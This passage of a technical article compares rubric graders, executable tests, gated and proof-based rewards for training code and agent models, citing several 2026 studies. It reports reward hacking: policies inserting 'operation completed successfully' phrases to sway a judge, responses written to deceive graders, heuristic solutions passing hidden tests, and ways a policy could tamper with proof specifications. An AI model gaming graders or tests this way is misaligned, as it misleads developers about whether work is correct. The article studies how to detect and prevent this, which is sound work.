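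Li and colleagues looked for this pattern in 392 tasks where no attempt passed every test. DeepSeek-R1 compared each failed program with a correct one and judged whether it was nearly correct or took an unproductive approach. Both kinds appeared in 318 tasks, and in 36.5% of those the best unproductive program passed more tests than the best nearly correct one. In 57.4% of the 392 tasks, an unproductive program had a positive advantage while a nearly correct one had a negative advantage. These labels come from a static grader and will contain errors, but a separate check did not depend on them. After one small training update on a group of attempts that all failed, the probability of a known correct solution barely changed.

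A program that passes 84% of its tests may still need a different algorithm, so partial credit can mislead even when every test result is accurate. In the tool-calling experiments, partial credit often helped, perhaps because a call with the right tool and parameter names is usually one edit away from a correct call.

### What a disagreement can prove

A disagreement proves that the rubric and the tests measure different things on that output. It doesn't identify which one is wrong.

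| Result | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| High rubric score, tests fail | The grader missed a fault, partial credit outweighed a wrong result, a test demanded one particular solution, or the test environment failed |
| Low rubric score, tests pass | The tests missed a fault, the rubric demanded one particular solution, the grader misread the code, or the agent took a shortcut |

A stricter check isn't necessarily better. When Raghavendra and colleagues' rubrics rejected patches that had passed the tests, about half of the failed criteria were useful. When Zhang's larger test set rejected programs that had passed the smaller one, about half of those programs were definitely wrong. Two checks can also agree on a wrong result if they miss the same errors. Shum and colleagues' grader was trained on test results, so it may have learned to approve what weak tests accept.

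New hidden tests can settle many disputes about results if they are based on the task description instead of the reference patch, and if neither the policy nor the rubric's author can see them. In the slope example, Program A would fail a test on a second data file with a known slope because it keeps the faulty rows, while Program B would pass whatever library it uses. If the tests are in doubt, a developer can relax the disputed requirement and run the failed patches again. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) accepts a relaxed test suite only if the unfixed code still fails it and the reference fix and the other patches that passed before still pass. Since weaker tests let more patches pass anyway, the study repeats the procedure on a control group of 296 tasks.

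Hidden tests have gaps too. In *EvilGenie*, three of Claude Code's solutions relied on a rule of thumb that doesn't solve the general problem, yet passed both the visible and the hidden tests. Four honest attempts by the agents passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one because the code was too slow or missed an edge case. Reading the code distinguished honest attempts from the rest better than hidden tests did. On problems with sound tests, two of the seven model judges made no errors that Gabor and colleagues could identify, though there were only 12 cases to detect. The judges had to decide whether a solution was a legitimate attempt, not whether it worked.

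Human reviewers can settle cases where the task is ambiguous, but they need a precise question. METR, an AI evaluation group, found in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that project maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 contributions. The agents were from 2024 and 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback.

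A maintainer can reject a working patch, for instance because it is hard to maintain, so the result doesn't mean that half of the patches were broken. When a rubric and a test disagree, reviewers should decide separately whether the task requires the disputed behavior, whether the code produces it when run, and whether they would accept the patch. They should do this without knowing which check approved the patch, and should also examine some patches on which both checks agreed.

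## Designs that tie rubric credit to results

New hidden tests and human reviewers can settle individual disputes, but a training run produces too many attempts for people to review. Some developers therefore build a check on results into the reward. The right check depends on why wrong code earned credit. Partial credit, a grader error and badly chosen criteria all raised Program A's score in the slope example, and each has its own remedies.

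### Gates and all-or-nothing rubrics

Suppose the developer puts a gate on the slope criterion, so that a program with the wrong slope earns nothing, and changes nothing else. Program A and both D programs then fall to 0, while B keeps its 0.6. B's advantage becomes +1.73 and each of the others' becomes −0.58, the same as if the reward had come from execution alone.

The rubric still matters when several programs are correct. If A were repaired and met every criterion, its advantage would be +1.41 and B's only +0.47. Training would then favor pandas and linregress even though B is also correct. A gate stops wrong programs from earning credit but doesn't fix criteria that are too narrow.

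A gate is also only as reliable as the check behind it. The static grader in the same example treated A's slope as correct, so A would pass the gate and get full marks. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes a reward with this weakness, used for small HTML applications. An application scores 0 if its format or source is invalid, 0.1 if the grader judges that it would not run, and otherwise between 0.2 and 1 according to the rubric. The grader makes that judgment from the code, and an error in the application's logic does not by itself limit the score to 0 or 0.1. The gates in *MATCH* and *OPENREWARD* do not depend on a grader's reading, because *MATCH* uses a comparison with a reference call and *OPENREWARD* uses a known verdict.

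The HTML reward does have one useful feature: unlike in a weighted average, each fault costs the same however long the rubric is.

The price of a gate is a sparse reward. A policy that solves a task 5% of the time produces no correct program in 44% of groups of 16, and with a gate it learns nothing from those groups. Requiring every criterion to pass costs even more. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, define such a reward as a product:

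R = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ

where each v is 1 if the output meets that criterion and 0 if not. They call this reward "exponentially sparse". If a policy meets each of ten criteria 90% of the time, and the criteria are independent, it meets all ten only 35% of the time. At 70% each, it meets all ten less than 3% of the time. Grader errors multiply too: a grader that recognises 95% of met criteria would give a flawless output full credit just 60% of the time.

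In the slope example, this rule would give the correct program, B, a reward of 0 because it doesn't use pandas. All four rewards would then be 0, and the group would drop out of the update. An all-or-nothing rubric needs criteria that every correct solution can meet. Tian and colleagues note that the rule still helps developers clean their data, because each failure belongs to a named criterion. They didn't train a model with this reward, and programs rather than rubric graders scored every task in their main experiments, so their work provides no evidence about how the reward affects a policy.

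Other designs fall between a gate and a plain sum. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, train models to answer questions about images, not to write code. They label each criterion essential or additional. An answer loses all credit if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two; otherwise it receives the weighted sum.

*Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026) gives failed programs partial credit but caps their score at 0. A C++ program that passes validation earns +1, while one that fails starts at −1 and gains credit for each individual check it passes. A program that passes the shared validation but fails a required check specific to its task also loses its positive score.

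As in SWE-TRACE, this gap guarantees that correct programs score higher than wrong ones. But when every attempt in the group fails, the partial credit can still reinforce a wrong program.

How much credit the easy stages earn also matters. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a total of 0.2 for valid Python, 0.4 if the program also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. The stages correspond to common ways of failing, such as crashing or printing nothing. In the slope example, A would earn 0.6 for printing the wrong slope, each D program would earn 0.4 and B would earn 1.0. A's reward would equal the group average, so training would neither encourage nor discourage it.

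### When the executable check counts for a tenth

A developer can also add a weighted executable check to the rubric score instead of using the check as a gate. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) does this to train a model that simulates the environments in which agents work. Given what an agent typed into a terminal, for instance, the model predicts what the terminal would print. Many of these predictions have a definite right answer.

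A judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The rubric score is the sum of the five ratings, so it runs from 5 to 25. For part of the data, a program also checks the prediction and returns either 0 or 25. The Qwen Team combines the rubric score and the program's check in a 9:1 ratio.

The check is one of three measures against reward hacking that the team observed. The policy had learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions, and to repeat key terms from the judge's prompt. The team also instructed the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct content is fully determined. Finally, a program extracts the marked prediction, so the judge does not receive the policy's reasoning.

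A tenth of the reward probably can't outweigh the rest. If the ratio describes the weights within each reward, failing the check lowers the reward by 2.5 points. Raising three of the five ratings by one level adds 2.7, so slightly inflated ratings would make up for a wrong prediction. The ratio could also mean that a tenth of the training examples use only the check. The rubric then couldn't outweigh the check on those examples, but no program would check the other nine-tenths. The team reports that training with the combined reward was stable, but it used all three measures together, so this doesn't show how much the check contributed.

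The table applies different weights to the slope example, using the lenient grader's scores and a check on the slope. Advantages are in brackets.

| Reward | A | B | Each D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric alone | 0.70 (+1.21) | 0.60 (+0.77) | 0.20 (−0.99) |
| Nine parts rubric, one part check | 0.63 (+0.98) | 0.64 (+1.02) | 0.18 (−1.00) |
| Equal parts | 0.35 (+0.04) | 0.80 (+1.62) | 0.10 (−0.83) |
| Rubric with a gate | 0 (−0.58) | 0.60 (+1.73) | 0 (−0.58) |

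At nine to one, the correct program scores barely higher than A, and training reinforces both almost equally. If the rubric score came from the static grader, which gives A full marks, A would earn 0.90 and still score well above the correct program. The check needs at least half the weight to guarantee that no failing program outscores a passing one, whatever their rubric scores. Even with half the weight on the check, A's advantage is slightly above zero.

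### Graders that inspect the finished work

A gate doesn't help if the grader misjudges the criterion it depends on. One remedy is to let the grader examine the work directly, as the Qwen Team's judge did when it operated web pages in a browser. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much this improves accuracy.

The BankerVerifierBench dataset covers 24 investment-banking tasks, such as building a model to value a company. The agents looked up data with tools and produced spreadsheets, presentations and documents, so the tasks are closer to tool use than to software development. Two bankers opened the files and independently judged 2,464 rubric criteria. They agreed on 92.1%, and a senior reviewer settled the rest.

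The agents had met 66.3% of the criteria, so plain accuracy would flatter a lenient grader, as it would have in RuVerBench. Dücker and colleagues therefore scored graders on how well they identified the unmet criteria:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of unmet criteria that the grader catches, and precision is the share of its rejections that are right. A grader that approves everything scores 0. This measure suits the problem of superficial compliance because every unmet criterion that a grader misses is wrongly marked as met.

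They compared three existing graders with their own agentic grader, Gandalf. Gandalf starts after the agent has finished and works on a temporary copy of the agent's files. It has a terminal, can run code and call the same data tools as the agent, and chooses what to inspect for each criterion. It runs under a separate user account and can't change the original work. The table shows the share of wrong verdicts on the banking tasks and on a second, unpublished set of 396 criteria for personal-assistant tasks, such as arranging a meeting.

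| Grader | What it examines | Banking | Assistant tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRubric | The trajectory, including tool calls and their outputs | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Archipelago | A list of changed files and the text extracted from them | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, following a fixed workflow | 18.5% | 19.8% |
| Gandalf | Whatever it chooses to open or run | 9.2% | 5.3% |

Agent-as-a-Judge could open files but still made the most errors on the banking tasks, so file access alone was not enough. The evidence a grader needs depends on the criterion. Extracted text contains most of what matters in a finished report, but it may not show whether an agent sent a message. The trajectory records any call that sends one, which probably explains why AutoRubric did almost as well as Gandalf on the assistant tasks. When a criterion required recalculating a figure, AutoRubric was wrong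 11.8% of the time and Gandalf 7.0%. All four graders had trouble tracing a value from one part of the work to another, with error rates between 14.1% and 28.8%.

Gandalf was often cheaper as well. With Gemini 3 Flash, it reached an F1 of 0.864 on the 24 banking tasks for a total of $9.81, while Archipelago reached 0.852 for $46.73. With GPT-5.4, Gandalf reached 0.892 for $49.46 and Archipelago 0.765 for $144.64. Archipelago makes a separate call for every criterion, while Gandalf grades about half a rubric in one session and reuses what it has already opened. AutoRubric resends the whole trajectory with each call, and a single banking task cost $189 with GPT-5.4, so the team stopped that run. On the shorter assistant tasks, AutoRubric was cheaper, at $1.43 compared with Gandalf's $7.68.

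Grading many criteria together reduced accuracy in RuVerBench, sometimes severely, but it had little effect on Gandalf, whose F1 was 0.870 with four criteria per session, 0.880 with 16 and 0.858 with 64. This may be because Gandalf can reopen files, so it depends less on having everything in context at once.

Even the cheaper configuration would be expensive for training. Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash costs about 41 cents per attempt, so grading one update with 128 tasks and 16 attempts at each would cost about $840.

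These results measure how accurately the graders score finished work, but not whether they stay accurate when a policy is trained against them. The dataset contains one attempt per task, from agents that had never trained against any of these graders, and Dücker and colleagues did not test whether a more accurate grader leads to a better policy. Gandalf still made errors on 9.2% of the banking criteria, and a policy could learn to exploit those errors if they follow a pattern.

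### Leaving the comparison to a program

Another way to reduce grader error is to have a language model extract the answer from a response and a program check it. In Yu and colleagues' system for image questions, the model copies out the relevant value without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. Criteria that no program can check go to a judge, which gets a reference text but not the image, so that it can't work out the answer itself and credit the response with it.

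Yu and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 deliberately faulty ones. The table shows how often the grader wrongly gave credit to three of the four kinds of faulty response. The fourth kind, irrelevant answers, rarely earned credit in any version.

| Faulty response | Program compares | Model decides alone | Program compares, but the model sees the correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
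| Gives no final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| Written to deceive the grader | 18.0% | 21.2% | 22.4% |

On ordinary responses, all three versions were correct about 95% of the time, so a standard accuracy test would not have shown the difference. The improvement is modest, and nearly a fifth of the deceptive responses still earned credit.

The full system also produced better policies than a reward for the final answer alone. On three different sets of training data, average accuracy on 15 benchmarks rose from 76.4% to 77.7%, from 76.4% to 78.1% and from 77.4% to 78.2%. These gains come from the rubric, the gate and the checking method together.

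With code, the model has to copy the value from the output of a fresh run rather than from the agent's closing message. The fresh run would expose Program A's mistake.

### Attacking a rubric before training

Even a perfect grader gives credit for wrong work if the rubric contains the wrong criteria. Before training, developers can look for such weaknesses by having another model try to exploit the rubric. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *ImpossibleRubrics*, using questions about documents, not code. Each of their 169 tasks calls for a firm conclusion that the supplied evidence can't support, so an honest answer has to say that the evidence is insufficient.

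In the test, a model writes a rubric from the question and the evidence. An attacking model reads the rubric and writes the answer it expects to score highest. A judge then scores this answer and a fixed honest one. Finally, another model checks the attacker's answer against a certificate, a prepared list of claims that the evidence does and does not allow. The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer violates the certificate but scores at least as high as the honest one.

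In one case, the question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence included no trials on preventing infection and did not give this probability. One criterion in the generated rubric gave full credit for answering 0.0%, as if the lack of trials proved that the drug had no effect. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

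Across 150 tasks, attackers exploited 8% to 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of 11 models had written them. On 45 tasks chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, they exploited 36% to 98%. They exploited none of the rubrics written to follow the certificates on those 45 tasks, so sound rubrics are possible for these tasks.

A general instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced the violation rate on the 45 hard tasks from 36% to 22% for rubrics written by Claude Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for those written by Claude Sonnet 5. However, the exact rates are unreliable. Using the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, Qin and colleagues measured a rate of 33%, 67% or 76%, depending on which model checked for violations.

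*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses attacks to repair the rubric. An attacker writes a response that meets every criterion but contains a serious fault. If the grader gives it full marks and a second model confirms the fault, a repair model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the faulty response loses credit and a reviewer agrees that the sound criteria remain intact. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

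In the slope example, the attacker might submit Program A's reversed filter. This filter satisfies "removes the faulty rows" under a lenient reading, so the repair could change the criterion to "fits the line only to rows with status 0". The attack would not reveal that the pandas criterion is so narrow that good responses score badly, because the attacker looks only for bad responses that score well.

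Yang and colleagues measured rubric quality by how often the better of two responses scored higher. The average over nine test sets rose from 70.1% for rubrics written in one step to 77.1% after the attacks. The gains were smaller on the two coding sets, from 69.2% to 72.6% and from 69.0% to 71.7%. Asking a model to describe possible faults without writing a response raised the average to only 71.7%. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the improvement did not come from longer rubrics.

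They also trained three small models with the repaired rubrics. These models did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric-writing methods, but the training and the tests used general chat requests, so the effect on code is unknown. The method needs many model calls for each rubric, but only once, before training. Language models also confirm the faults, so a mistake at that stage can make a rubric worse.

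### Penalising wrong and unnecessary content

Designers can use attacks to find and add missing criteria one at a time, but nobody can list every fault in advance. In the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, criteria that check for incorrect statements or contradictions carried only 3.6% of the total weight. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges everything in an answer, whether or not a criterion mentions it. Its experiments cover medicine and science, not code.

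A model first splits the answer into units of about one sentence. The grader decides whether each unit is factually correct and whether it is necessary. To judge necessity, the system gives each criterion one point, which it divides equally among the units that address that criterion. Five sentences that make the same point therefore get a fifth of a point each. A unit is necessary if its total reaches a threshold set by the grader. The reward combines two numbers:

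reward = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

Precision P is the share of units that are both necessary and correct. R is the usual rubric score, and β sets how much it counts relative to precision. Because the combined score is a weighted harmonic mean, a high rubric score can't make up for very low precision.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on medical questions, with GPT-5.4 as the evaluator. The new reward uses β = 1.

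| Training reward | Rubric score | Precision | Preferred to the untrained model | Length relative to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 46.6 | | 1.0 |
| Rubric alone | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| Rubric plus general criteria for necessity and correctness | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 3.5 |
| Rubric with more weight on criteria against errors and unwanted content | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5% | 3.7 |
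| Rubric and precision | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 1.5 |

The third and fourth rows show results for a fix that follows from Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that rubrics mostly reward the presence of content. Adding general criteria against bad content, or giving them more weight, hardly helped. Measuring precision separately did help, but it lowered the rubric score by about three points. In science, the preference rate rose less, from 38.6% to 61.5%.

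Precision would be less useful for code, where one wrong line can make the result wrong. Suppose a grader divided Program A into five steps and found four of them necessary and correct. With the lenient rubric score of 0.7, A's reward would be 0.747. Program B, with no wrong steps but a rubric score of 0.6, would get almost the same reward, 0.75. A precision score could discourage needless code, but it can't replace a check of the result.

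### Proofs and the need for an audit

A proof checker can cover every possible input to a program, while running the program checks only the inputs that somebody tries. The checker takes the program and a formal specification, which states exactly what the program must guarantee, and derives a list of proof obligations, such as showing that an array index always stays within bounds. The program's author usually has to add annotations that help the checker complete the proof.

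*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) uses such checkers to compute a reward. The policy receives a specification, writes the program and its proof, and can revise both for up to 20 turns. Because most first attempts fail, the policy earns partial credit for the weighted share of obligations it proves. A separately trained model can help complete the proof.

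The table shows results for a 35-billion-parameter model on new tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of programs in a language designed for proofs. In the easier task, the program is already correct and lacks only the annotations.

| Training | Annotations only | Program and proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
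| Partial credit for obligations | 76.7% | 93.5% |

The last two rows show how much a sparse reward can hurt performance. The sparse reward and partial credit did about equally well on annotations, but partial credit did 22.5 points better when the policy had to write everything. In Li and colleagues' experiments, credit for the share of tests passed brought no such benefit. One possible reason is that proving another obligation is usually a step towards a full proof, while passing another test often isn't a step towards a correct program. A complete proof also earns at least two points, compared with at most one for a partial proof.

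This reward still needed an integrity audit, because a proof checker answers only the question it receives. A policy could weaken the specification until any program satisfied it, exclude the difficult inputs, or tell the checker to assume what the proof was supposed to show. The audit compares the submitted specification with the original and searches the proof for unproved assumptions. Its penalties produce this order:

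| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete, honest proof | 2 to 3 |
| Partial, honest proof | 0 to 1 |
| Complete proof of a changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should show | −2 or less |

Besides those forms of tampering, proofs also allow superficial compliance. A loop in a program needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass, and a policy could write "true", which the checker would accept as proved. Ma and colleagues therefore fix the list of obligations before the attempt begins, so that proving an empty invariant earns nothing. The all-or-nothing run also used the audit, so the comparison doesn't show how often a policy would have cheated without it.

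A proof also doesn't show that code outside it is correct. In another experiment, the agent had to repair a real Python project and prove correct a separate small program that captured the required behavior. Training raised the share of issues whose repair passed the project's hidden tests from 59.6% to 72.5%. The share with a complete proof rose from 76.1% to 88.1%, so in some cases the agent proved the small program correct but failed to fix the project.

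The specification can also be wrong. If the developer who specified the slope task had confused the two status codes, the checker would certify Program A and reject Program B.
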